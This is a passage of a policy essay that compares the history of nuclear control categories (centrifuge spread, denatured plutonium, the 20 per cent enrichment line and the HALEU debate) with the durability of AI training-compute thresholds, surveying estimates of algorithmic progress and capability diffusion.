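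The most developed criticism comes from Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. He argues that a country that acquires a technology still has to put it into production and fit it into a working weapons programme, while other countries try to stop it. Blueprints leave out tacit knowledge, the know-how that engineers pick up through practice and can't fully write down. Using them also takes suppliers, materials and skills that the recipient may not have.

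Montgomery uses the Khan network as the main example and argues that, on balance, it slowed the spread of the bomb, although most people regard it as a disaster for nonproliferation. Khan stole an incomplete and inaccurate design that Urenco had already abandoned. The machine was supercritical, with several rotor sections joined by flexible bellows, and it displaced a simpler one that Pakistanis had been planning. Montgomery cites Kemp's own estimate that the Pakistani design took six years to complete, three times the average for the independent programmes. Iran inherited the same flawed machine and did not test a centrifuge of a new design until 2009. Because the customers all used similar parts, British and American intelligence could follow the shipments and knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya.

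That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Pakistan did get its bomb material, and nobody knows whether Iran or Libya would have started at all without a seller. But the comparison between two years and six supports both sides. It suggests that a competent team working alone can build a simple centrifuge, as Kemp says, and that governments which doubt their own engineers will try to buy a shortcut and lose time as a result.

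The two sides also largely discuss different countries. The countries Kemp counts as independent successes include Italy and Sweden, which had strong industries and never built a bomb. The critics mostly write about governments that wanted one, several of which ran their programmes badly. Kemp accepts that a state must know how to manage research, and he names Libya and possibly Iraq as countries whose own institutions held them back. His claim about nearly all states is therefore an extrapolation from countries that chose to try. He is probably right about what building a centrifuge requires and too confident about what a weak government can organise.

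### How "decades" depends on the end point

People often say that enrichment took decades to spread. Measured from 1946, when the consultants drew their line, the centrifuge gives several answers.

| End point | Date | Years after 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable design exists | 1952 | 6 |
| A US contractor judges a small secret plant feasible | 1960 | 14 |
| A large centrifuge plant is running | 1962–64 | 16–18 |
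| A newcomer, Pakistan, makes bomb-grade uranium with centrifuges | by the mid-1980s | under 40 |
| The technical barrier has gone for most states, in Kemp's view | 1970s and 1980s | about 25–45 |

Each figure is twelve years longer if the count starts from Beams's 1934 experiment. A still later end point would be dozens of states having used centrifuges to arm themselves, which has not happened.

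The right date for when a boundary began to fail depends on what the boundary relied on. The 1946 scheme relied on enrichment plants being too big to hide, so its trouble began by 1960, long before any poor country made bomb material with centrifuges. A rule that relied on only a few states having the skill would have lasted into the 1970s or 1980s. It is fair to say that the ability took decades to spread, but engineers took less time than that to make the machine work.

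### What held the centrifuge back

Engineering explains the delay up to 1952 but little of the delay after that, because the basic machine existed by then. High-performance versions still needed better materials and years of work, but a bomb-maker could build a bomb without them.

Secrecy delayed the centrifuge's spread less than its supporters hoped. The Soviet Union kept the design to itself for about four years, until Zippe left. The Western agreement came after he had published the essentials, and Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's centrifuge programme, later said that he got Zippe's report from an Italian on its original distribution list. In 1964 Union Carbide raised its estimates to eight years for a highly industrial country and nine for an intermediate one, or five and seven if the country knew of American developments. By these rough estimates, keeping the remaining secrets perfectly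 would have delayed a capable country by two or three years.

Export controls mattered most for countries that could not make their own parts. Union Carbide thought in 1964 that the least industrial countries could not develop centrifuges alone, and would need about nine years even with foreign advisers, American know-how and imported equipment. Controls on that equipment could therefore stop some of them or force them into a black market that intelligence agencies could watch. Kemp, though sceptical, wants to keep the controls for this reason and because they limit the spread of better machines. But the controls did little to stop a country with decent workshops, and the United States enforced them half-heartedly against Pakistan because it wanted Pakistan's help in the Cold War.

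Most countries that could enrich uranium but built no bomb probably did not want one. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 more states might have nuclear weapons within a decade, and his Defense Department expected eight. Knox and Squassoni (2021) count nine nuclear-armed states. Kemp says most countries with centrifuges stopped at having the option to build a bomb, because building one would have damaged their relations with allies and trading partners. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives much of the credit to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, whose members see a benefit in their neighbours' restraint.

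Demand for the centrifuge was also weak for a long time. The United States already had its diffusion plants. It led the world in centrifuge performance for 25 years without ever commercialising its designs (Kemp 2009, *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development*). A government that wanted a bomb could use plutonium instead, as North Korea did for its first test in 2006. The slow spread of centrifuges is therefore poor evidence of how fast they could have spread if many governments had badly wanted them.

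## Nuclear categories that proved wrong early or were redrawn

The centrifuge took about fourteen years to weaken the 1946 plan, but the plan's reliance on denaturing, or spoiling bomb material with other isotopes, needed correcting much sooner. The State Department released the plan on 28 March 1946 and issued a public correction twelve days later. Time magazine had called the consultants' statement about denaturing the "heart & soul" of the plan, because the Authority would hand out denatured material freely.

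Two of the three "safe" entries on the Acheson-Lilienthal Report's list, small research reactors and large power reactors, depended on denaturing, which meant adding isotopes to the fuel to make it unsuitable for bombs. The power reactors depended on it most because they held enough material for bombs.

### Uranium and plutonium

The denaturant for U-235 is U-238. Most of the neutrons in a chain reaction have too little energy to split U-238, so enough of it prevents an explosion. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), writing in Science, put the lower limit for an explosive chain reaction at about 6 per cent U-235. Just above that level, the bomb would be prohibitively large. Most power reactors use fuel at 3 to 5 per cent.

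A government that wanted the U-235 back would have to enrich the fuel further, but not from the beginning. By the formula for separative work, with 0.3 per cent U-235 left in the waste, about two thirds of the work needed to reach 90 per cent has already been done for fuel at 4 per cent, and about nine tenths for fuel at 20 per cent.

Plutonium's main denaturant, Pu-240, forms on its own in a reactor when Pu-239, the isotope bomb-makers prefer, absorbs a neutron without splitting. Military reactor operators remove the fuel early to limit Pu-240. Power companies leave their fuel in for years, which produces what is called reactor-grade plutonium. According to the lecture notes in Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan*, the less desirable isotopes can make up as much as 40 per cent of it.

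Pu-240 gives off neutrons spontaneously. A bomb has to bring its material together before the chain reaction starts, and a stray neutron can start the reaction too soon, which is called preinitiation. The bomb then blows itself apart with most of its plutonium unused. Adding enough U-238 to uranium prevents a nuclear explosion, but adding Pu-240 to plutonium does not, because fast neutrons can split Pu-240 as well. Pu-240 makes the explosion smaller and less predictable, though better bomb design can recover some of the lost yield.

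This undermines the estimate that a government would need two or three years to turn a diverted power reactor into a few bombs. One of the slow steps was separating the fuel from its denaturant. A bomb-maker using plutonium could skip that step, though not the others, by accepting a weaker or less reliable weapon.

Reactors running on denatured uranium had a related problem. To keep a licensed power reactor from making new bomb material, the consultants wanted no extra uranium or thorium inside it and suggested fixed iron or lead for its structure. But the denaturant, U-238, would produce some plutonium. Calling such a reactor safe therefore depended partly on how little plutonium it made and how hard that plutonium was to use.

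### The correction of April 1946

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, called together twelve of its scientists to write the correction. Two of them, Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas of Monsanto, had also been on the board that wrote the plan. The scientists said in a statement printed with *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that controls based only on denaturing could not provide adequate safety. For some materials, denaturing would "not completely preclude making atomic weapons" but would make the weapons much less effective. The scientists could not name the materials because of secrecy, but plutonium fits the description.

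They also qualified how much delay it would provide. Building separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, but if the plants already existed, it would take some months. They thought it unwise to count on even one year without reasonable assurance that there were no such plants. The safety of a licensed reactor therefore depended on how well the Authority could find secret enrichment plants, and the centrifuge later made them much harder to find.

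In the chapter on safe and dangerous activities in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants called it "dubious" that anyone would find a way to use denatured material in a bomb, and thought it would take a very large scientific effort. They accepted that it might be possible in principle, and cited this as a reason to re-examine the line between the two constantly. According to Nuclear Policy 101, several of the scientific advisers already knew that better designs might overcome preinitiation. Scientists had proposed such designs before the first atomic test in July 1945, and American tests proved them in the late 1940s.

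### The 1962 test and Carson Mark's assessment

In 1962 the United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium under the Nevada desert. The government did not disclose the test until 1977, so for fifteen years the public argued about the safety of civilian plutonium without knowing about the most relevant experiment. In 1994 the Energy Department added that Britain had supplied the plutonium and that the yield was less than 20 kilotons.

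The 1962 test of "reactor-grade" plutonium proves less than it first seems to, because officials later redrew the category. At the time, it covered any plutonium with more than 7 per cent Pu-240. In the 1970s officials introduced "fuel-grade" for the range from about 7 to 19 per cent and kept "reactor-grade" for anything above that. The US Department of Energy did not publish the exact composition of the plutonium in the test, so it may have contained less Pu-240 than plutonium from a modern power station.

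J. Carson Mark, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos until 1973, made the technical case in a 1993 paper, *Explosive Properties of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*. He calculated that a bomb like the one tested in July 1945 would still yield around half a kiloton if the chain reaction started at the worst possible moment. He also concluded that a simple design would not be appreciably harder to develop with reactor-grade plutonium than with weapons-grade plutonium. The Energy Department similarly judged, in a 1997 assessment quoted by Kemp and colleagues, that even an unsophisticated state or group could get a reliable yield of "one or a few kilotons" with first-generation technology. The Nagasaki bomb yielded about 20 kilotons, so the scientists of April 1946 had described the effect quite accurately.

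Supporters of recycling plutonium as reactor fuel reply that this is a poor route to weapons. Reactor-grade plutonium is hotter and more radioactive than weapons-grade plutonium, so it is harder to handle and store in a weapon, and military planners dislike a bomb with an uncertain yield. A government with a reactor can get better plutonium by taking the fuel out early, or it can enrich uranium. No country is known to have built its arsenal from the spent fuel of ordinary power reactors.

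They are probably right about what most governments would choose. But the 1946 category was still wrong, because the consultants had said that, with minimal supervision, safe activities were "physically incapable" of contributing to atomic weapons, whatever the operators intended. A poor route to a weapon could still suit a government in a hurry or a terrorist group that had stolen the material, since neither would need a dependable arsenal.

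### Where the 20 per cent line came from

In 1946 the consultants gave no enrichment cutoff for denatured uranium. The category survives today as "low-enriched" uranium, which regulators define as containing less than 20 per cent U-235. They call uranium at 20 per cent or above "highly enriched" and treat only that as directly usable in a bomb.

The number dates from 1954, when the United States was preparing to export research reactors under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Higher enrichment allows a smaller reactor core and a more intense supply of neutrons, so designers wanted as much as they could safely have. IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, quotes the advice of Lawrence Hafstad, an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Los Alamos had told the Commission that uranium at 10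 per cent was unsuitable for any practical weapon. Hafstad recommended exporting nothing above 20 per cent, and treating uranium between 10 and 20 per cent as harmless only if each country's total stayed below

M = 2 / C^1.7

where M is the mass of uranium in kilograms and C is the share of U-235. The limit comes to 100 kilograms at 10 per cent enrichment and 31 kilograms at 20 per cent. The original line therefore had two parts, an enrichment and a quantity, and it counted everything a country held.

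Early exports followed Hafstad's advice, but the Commission later dropped the quantity limit. After a study in the mid-1960s, it exempted any amount of uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent from its domestic security rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the Commission's regulatory work, adopted the same cut-off in 1979. The reasons are unclear because the details remain classified.

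Governments did not always respect the enrichment limit either. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union courted allies by sending reactors fuelled with uranium enriched above 90 per cent to about forty countries without nuclear weapons. The United States revived the 20 per cent limit for new reactor exports after India's 1974 test. After the attacks of September 2001, both suppliers began converting the exported reactors to fuel enriched to 19.75 per cent.

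Kemp and colleagues suggest why the 20 per cent line seemed acceptable without a quantity limit. A bomb made from uranium just below 20 per cent would need far more material than a single research reactor held, and regulators thought it implausible that thieves would raid several reactors at once. The Commission's industry advisers also expected reactors to move to plutonium fuel, so that a little extra risk from uranium would hardly matter. Uranium turned out to be more plentiful and cheaper than they expected, so the move to plutonium didn't happen.

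### The request to move it

Many designers of new reactors want fuel enriched to just below the 20 per cent line. They call it high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, which usually means uranium with between 5 and 20 per cent U-235, although some specialists start at 10. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, writes that reactor projects need anywhere from hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes. A reactor with three tonnes of fuel at just under 20 per cent would hold about a hundred times Hafstad's limit for a whole country.

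In June 2024 Kemp and colleagues argued that uranium enriched above about 12 per cent could make a practical weapon. They estimated that a bomb containing between several hundred kilograms and about a tonne of 19.75 per cent enriched fuel could match or exceed the Hiroshima explosion. The bomb would be heavy, but an aircraft, a delivery van or a boat could carry it. They asked Congress to order a new study by the weapons laboratories, with independent review, and proposed limiting power-reactor fuel to less than 10 to 12 per cent enrichment. Operators who kept using richer fuel would have to protect large amounts of it as Category I material, for which security must prevent theft. The fuel's existing classification, Category II, requires only that security detect theft early.

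The estimate of 12 per cent is uncertain because it is based on a simplified Manhattan Project formula and unclassified data. But Mark had made the same basic claim forty years earlier, when he told Congress in 1984 that uranium enriched to as little as 10 per cent could be used in weapons.

The American Nuclear Society (2024) replied in September that the article contained no new information to justify a change. It said that research reactors had run on such fuel for sixty years without evidence of attempted diversion, and that making a bomb from the fuel would be very complex and, for some fuel types, impossible. It also objected to the United States changing the definition of weapons-usable uranium on its own, since other countries use the same definitions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

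The sixty-year record is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes mostly from reactors that held small amounts of the material. The quantities have since changed, so the rule cannot be defended on the grounds that the physics is old. The objection to the United States acting alone is stronger. If American and international definitions differed, exporters and inspectors would have to work with both, and other suppliers could keep selling fuel that the United States called dangerous.

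Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, also find the technical argument unconvincing. They add that regulators should set the maximum enrichment by weighing the risk against the benefits of more enriched fuel, and that a lower limit would be a real disadvantage for nuclear technology. Kemp and colleagues think that many designs could run on fuel enriched to 10 to 12 per cent with only modest economic effects. The two sides therefore disagree about reactor economics as well as bombs, so a classified weapons study would settle only part of the dispute.

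The official response has been slow. Jill Hruby, then head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, wrote in January 2025 that the agency was finalising plans to commission a report from the National Academies. In her letter, published by NNSA (2025), she named reactor type, fuel quantity and fuel form as important factors alongside enrichment. Considering all of these would be a return to something like Hafstad's approach.

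The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) has gone further on security, proposing new rules in June for guarding Category II material at fixed sites, to replace requirements from 1979. Operators would have to provide "prompt" instead of "early" detection of theft, but the 20 per cent boundary would not change. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) attacks most of the wider package but welcomes this part as a recognition that HALEU is more dangerous than regulators had assumed. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 12 January 2027 as the planned date for the final rule.

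Companies have meanwhile kept building under the existing limit. In January 2026 the Energy Department awarded $2.7 billion in enrichment contracts, including $900 million each to two companies for HALEU. Each new contract gives another company a reason to oppose a lower limit. According to World Nuclear Association's *High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium (HALEU)*, a plant in Ohio had made more than 1,900 kilograms of HALEU by June. In November, Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Expand Uranium Enrichment* (2026) still described a 12 per cent limit as the view of some experts.

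### Tracers, research reactors and uranium mines

Some entries on the 1946 list have lasted. The consultants called radioactive tracers "perhaps the clearest case" of a safe activity, and eighty years later nobody has found a way to make an atomic bomb from them. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes changes to its rules on nuclear materials* (2026) describes wide use of nuclear materials in industry, medicine and research. Regulators guard larger radioactive sources partly because someone could use them to contaminate a city, but the consultants were classifying activities by a different danger, that of making atomic bombs.

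The entry on small research reactors has also held up fairly well, if one reads the whole entry and not just its name. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor supplied by Canada, but that was a 40-megawatt reactor that ran on natural uranium and produced plutonium in quantity, so the consultants' test would have classed it as dangerous.

The entry on uranium mining proved too strict in practice. The consultants proposed an international monopoly when experts believed uranium was very scarce, and scarcity would have made the mines much easier to police. Prospectors then found much more uranium, and governments left the mines in national and private hands. Countries now trade uranium routinely, and the United States imports nearly all the uranium concentrate that its power stations use. International controls concentrate on later steps, especially enrichment and plutonium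 extraction. The consultants were right about what a mine contributes to a bomb, but governments were unwilling to accept international ownership of all the mines.

### Which failures were errors

The safe rating for denatured plutonium was mostly an error. In March 1946, anyone with all the facts would have known that bomb designers had promising ideas for getting around the denaturing, and two of the plan's authors signed the correction within two weeks. It could also be argued that the rating went out of date, since nobody tested those ideas until the late 1940s, but even then it lasted only two or three years.

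The delay from denaturing uranium shrank. One to three years was a sensible estimate when a government had to build a diffusion plant, but it was too long once small centrifuge plants became practical.

The 20 per cent line failed in both ways. Dropping the quantity limit was an error, because the Commission already had advice that quantity mattered between 10 and 20 per cent. The error did little harm while the fuel was rare. The rule began to go out of date decades later, when companies designed reactors that needed tonnes of the fuel, although uranium at 19.75 per cent was no more explosive than before.

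Mining is the closest example of a list going out of date because it controlled something needlessly. The consultants had good reason to believe in 1946 that ore was scarce, but later exploration showed that it wasn't. Of all these failures, only the shrinking delay for uranium came mainly from a new machine.

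## How fast the computing needed for a given AI ability falls

A limit on training compute is more vulnerable to improvements in technique than most of the nuclear categories were, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. Most published estimates of the rate of improvement lie between about 2× and 60× a year. At 2×, the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, and at 60× it halves every two months. The estimates differ partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers measure different things.

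### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given ability, through better methods or data. Researchers usually give it as a multiple. At 3× a year, reaching the same ability next year will take a third as much compute as it does today. The halving time at r× a year is 12 × ln 2 / ln r months, which is 7.6 months for 3× and 3.6 months for 10×.

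Effective compute combines these savings with growth in the compute that developers use. Suppose a model needed 10²⁴ FLOP last year to pass a medical exam, and this year's methods need only a third of that. A run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the new methods then has an effective compute three times as large, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because last year's methods would have needed that much to match the result. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates that effective compute has grown by about 10× a year.

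METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, asks in its pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) how much more compute a team with the older algorithms would have needed if it had about three months to adapt them to the bigger run. Almost nobody does that experiment, because it would mean spending a lot of money on an obsolete model. Researchers have to infer the answer from models that developers chose to train for other reasons.

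### Catch-up and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed for an ability some model already has. Frontier progress is the contribution of better methods to abilities no model has had before. The two can differ greatly. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes frontier advances mainly to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Over the same period, the compute needed for modest abilities fell by as much as 8,000-fold.

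Followers probably catch up faster because they know that the ability is possible, and often roughly how the leader achieved it. They can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation reduces the computing needed for an existing ability but doesn't by itself produce a better model than the one it copies.

The rate that matters for a fixed limit is catch-up, because a dangerous model trained below the limit is no less dangerous if a bigger model reached the same ability first. Frontier progress matters for predicting when the dangerous ability will first appear.

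The measured catch-up rate comes from a world in which some developers keep training much larger models and everyone else learns from them. If a treaty stopped all training above 10²⁴ FLOP, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose, followers could learn only from existing models, and catch-up would probably slow down. A law that only required developers to report large training runs would not have this effect.

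### The main estimates

The usual reference is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which used data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how the compute needed for a fixed performance had changed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their result as a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. A separate study of image recognition found a halving time of nine months, with an even wider interval.

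The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Its data also end before "reasoning" models appeared, so it is best read as a record of past progress.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, go out of date quickly because models soon get nearly everything right. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

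C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its methods and data. The number k says how much extra compute helps. To estimate it, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, so that only compute varied. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their averages were Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, which gives about 6× a year.

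Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty, used a more direct method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He took a score on an index that averages ten benchmarks, found the model that had reached it with the least compute so far, and tracked how that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. He repeated this for different scores. The median rate was 16× a year, and an average weighted by how much he trusted each rate was about 60×. Overall, he expected a fall of 20× over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×.

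He checked the result against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better on tests with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which implies that the compute needed fell by about 40× a year. But it also produced much longer chains of reasoning when answering questions, so the extra computing needed to run it offset some of the saving in training.

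Experiments give lower figures. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with old and new methods and extrapolated the differences to larger scales. They first estimated progress from 2012 to 2023 at 2.23× a year, then revised this to about 2.1×. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested combinations of public training recipes and data sets from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Using the newest recipe and data set together gave a gain of 1.57× a year.

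Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 statistical studies, reviewed the evidence in February 2026 for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. His best guess, which covers all training, is that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. He says this guess might change from day to day.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Halving time |
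|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023, extrapolated from small runs | about 2.1× | 11 months |
| Patel and Han | Pre-training, 2019–2025, runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57× | 18 months |
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models, mostly pre-training | about 6× | 5 months |
| Scher | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2–3 months |
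| Ho's review for Epoch AI | All training, best guess | about 10× | 4 months |

Ho's 10× seems a reasonable working figure for catch-up, though it isn't a measurement. The 2024 estimate is probably too low for recent models because it leaves out everything developers do after pre-training. Scher's 60× depends on a few very steep trends, and he doesn't expect that rate to continue.

### Why the estimates disagree

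Ho and colleagues had 179 models on their scale, but they estimated k, the value that matters most, from only twelve. These were four models from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. The Llama 2 models imply progress of 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 models imply 20×, a difference the researchers could not explain. Their full range runs from 1×, meaning no progress, to 50×.

Scher's method has a similar weakness. His rates for individual scores run from about 2× a year to nearly 30,000×. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho gives an example of how such numbers arise. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extended over a year, that would be progress of 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold. But the difference really shows that xAI had used much more compute than OpenAI to reach the same level.

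Developers often keep their training compute secret, so researchers have to estimate it or leave the model out. Scher's method is especially sensitive to errors in these estimates because it uses the model with the least training compute at each level of ability. A model whose compute is underestimated by a factor of ten is therefore likely to be selected and skew the trend. An early version of his analysis gave a fall of about 200× a year because of a few wrong entries, which he then corrected.

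Parker Whitfill, another researcher, has a more basic objection to the 2024 study. Its statistical model wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. If the biggest spenders also have the best methods, the model attributes to compute some of the gains that came from methods, and so underestimates progress. If companies spend heavily to make up for poor methods, it overestimates progress. Ho accepts that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than he and his colleagues estimated, and describes this as potentially devastating. Whitfill and two colleagues later also estimated 3× a year, with an interval of 2× to 40×.

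#### Better data counted as better algorithms

Ho also noted that the higher rates are hard to explain by what developers have invented. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart. If efficiency had risen 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two have broadly similar designs.

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that the main improvement has been in the training data. Meta's Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages with little filtering. Alibaba's Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of machine-written mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, chosen to improve its performance on the kind of task that benchmarks measure. At least some of the difference between the two models therefore comes from their data rather than from better algorithms.

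Patel and Han found that switching from 2019 to 2025 data made training 12 times as efficient, and switching from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. Making both changes made it about 15 times as efficient, well short of the 44 times expected from multiplying the two gains. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern among changes to a model's design. Their improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain together, although the separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold. A company that multiplies the gains it measured separately for each invention will therefore tend to overestimate its progress.

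Developers can also reduce the compute needed by training a small model on a larger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Ho describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's ability for 3 per cent of its training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's training, so the saving looks like algorithmic progress even though someone had to train the large model first. This may be the right way to count for a legal limit, since the small model's training run is the one that would have to comply. But only developers with access to the larger model's outputs can make this saving.

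A sceptical essay from February 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, examines the falling cost of training a model as good as GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, a program called nanochat could train an equally good model for $73, roughly 600 times less. The essay suggests that this could break down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from running the hardware more efficiently and 8× from better data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, by 40× together, or about 1.7× a year. That is close to Patel and Han's result, although the breakdown is a guess and GPT-2 is very weak by current standards.

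#### What happens after pre-training

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pre-training, such as rewarding it for correct solutions to mathematics problems. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe that improvements increasingly come from post-training. But companies publish so little about the compute they use for it that nobody can work out a reliable trend.

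The existing figures are rough. A 2025 estimate treats the move to early reasoning models as equivalent to about ten times more pre-training compute on some science and mathematics tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once gave an informal figure of 3× a year for post-training without explaining it. The 2024 study and the small experiments leave out these gains, so their rates probably underestimate total progress.

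Benchmarks may bias the result in the opposite direction, because developers train their models to do well on them. Ho makes only a small correction for this, since the models also improve on tasks nobody trained them for. That seems fair for general ability, but general benchmarks may be a poor guide to how much compute a model needs for a specific dangerous task, such as designing a pathogen.

### Better methods help large runs more

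Most estimates assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that this is true of most small improvements but not of the most important one, the Transformer, whose advantage over an older design called the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. Researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017. It soon replaced the LSTM, and nearly all current language models use it.

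This is because each design has its own scaling law, an equation for how the model's error falls as compute rises. Ignoring error that no amount of training can remove, suppose the old design's error is A/Cᵃ and the new design's is B/Cᵇ, where C is compute and b is larger than a. To match the new design trained with compute C, the old design needs C multiplied by a factor proportional to C^(b/a − 1). The saving therefore grows as training runs get larger, even if nobody invents anything else.

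In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high level of error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this gap to 352 times at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data, known as Chinchilla scaling, multiplies the saving by 3.7. All the other improvements together multiply it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360×. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a total saving of less than 100×, even with generous allowances for better data.

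The yearly rate therefore depends on the model used as the baseline. A series of ever larger Transformers seems to become more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but may show no progress when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Some of what the 2024 study recorded as a steady stream of inventions was probably one invention bringing larger gains as companies bought more chips.

For people with little computing, progress has therefore been much slower. Gundlach and colleagues think better algorithms may have cut the computing needed for a tiny run of 10¹⁶ FLOP only 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better hardware. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses the higher figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, estimates that from 2017 to 2025 efficiency doubled about every seven months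 with the actual growth in compute, but only about every thirteen months with runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the progress at that fixed size came from the single switch to Transformers.

Forethought concludes that a hard cap on the size of training runs would hold up better than people had thought. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them, so abilities eventually stop improving once compute stops growing.

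I would not lean on this too heavily. *(removed)*

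## How AI abilities spread through cheaper chips, cheaper use and copied models

An AI ability can also reach more people without any improvement in training methods, because chips get cheaper, finished models get cheaper to run, and people can copy a model's weights. Cheaper chips don't bring a dangerous model under a compute threshold, since a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP still takes 10²⁶ FLOP when chips cost half as much. But more developers can afford to reach the threshold, so a government has more of them to watch. A limit on training doesn't apply to copying a finished model, because copying involves no training.

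### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, split the path from money to a trained model into two conversions:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is a developer's spending on computing, f_h converts dollars into operations, f_a converts operations into performance, and p is the finished model's performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better methods improve f_a. A given level of performance therefore costs less each year, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). For example, training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys a better model each year, so the biggest spenders keep moving ahead (the performance effect).

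Suppose that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as many operations and an ability needs only a third as many as the year before. The cost of the ability then falls by a factor of 4.5 each year. An ability that costs $100 million today would cost $22 million next year and about $1 million in three years. A company that still spent $100 million next year would get a model that would cost $450 million today. The leading companies have also increased their spending, and Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year.

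Large developers will therefore usually discover a dangerous ability first, and others will get it later. Pilz and colleagues want governments to watch the largest developers closely and use the time before an ability spreads to prepare defences. For example, a leading company could use its best model to find security holes before others can exploit them with weaker models. They accept that this may fail in biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

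The leaders' advantage also shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so further improvement has little value. Some harmful tasks may be similar. If a model can already guide someone through making a weapon, a more capable model elsewhere does not make that person less dangerous.

How soon followers catch up depends on how they get the ability. With costs falling 4.5× a year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would need about three years to match the leader's current model. If better methods cut the operations needed by 10× a year, which was Ho's best guess for Epoch AI, the developer would need a little under two years. Both figures assume that the follower trains its own model and that public methods are as good as the leader's. A follower who can copy a model catches up much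 sooner.

### The price of computing

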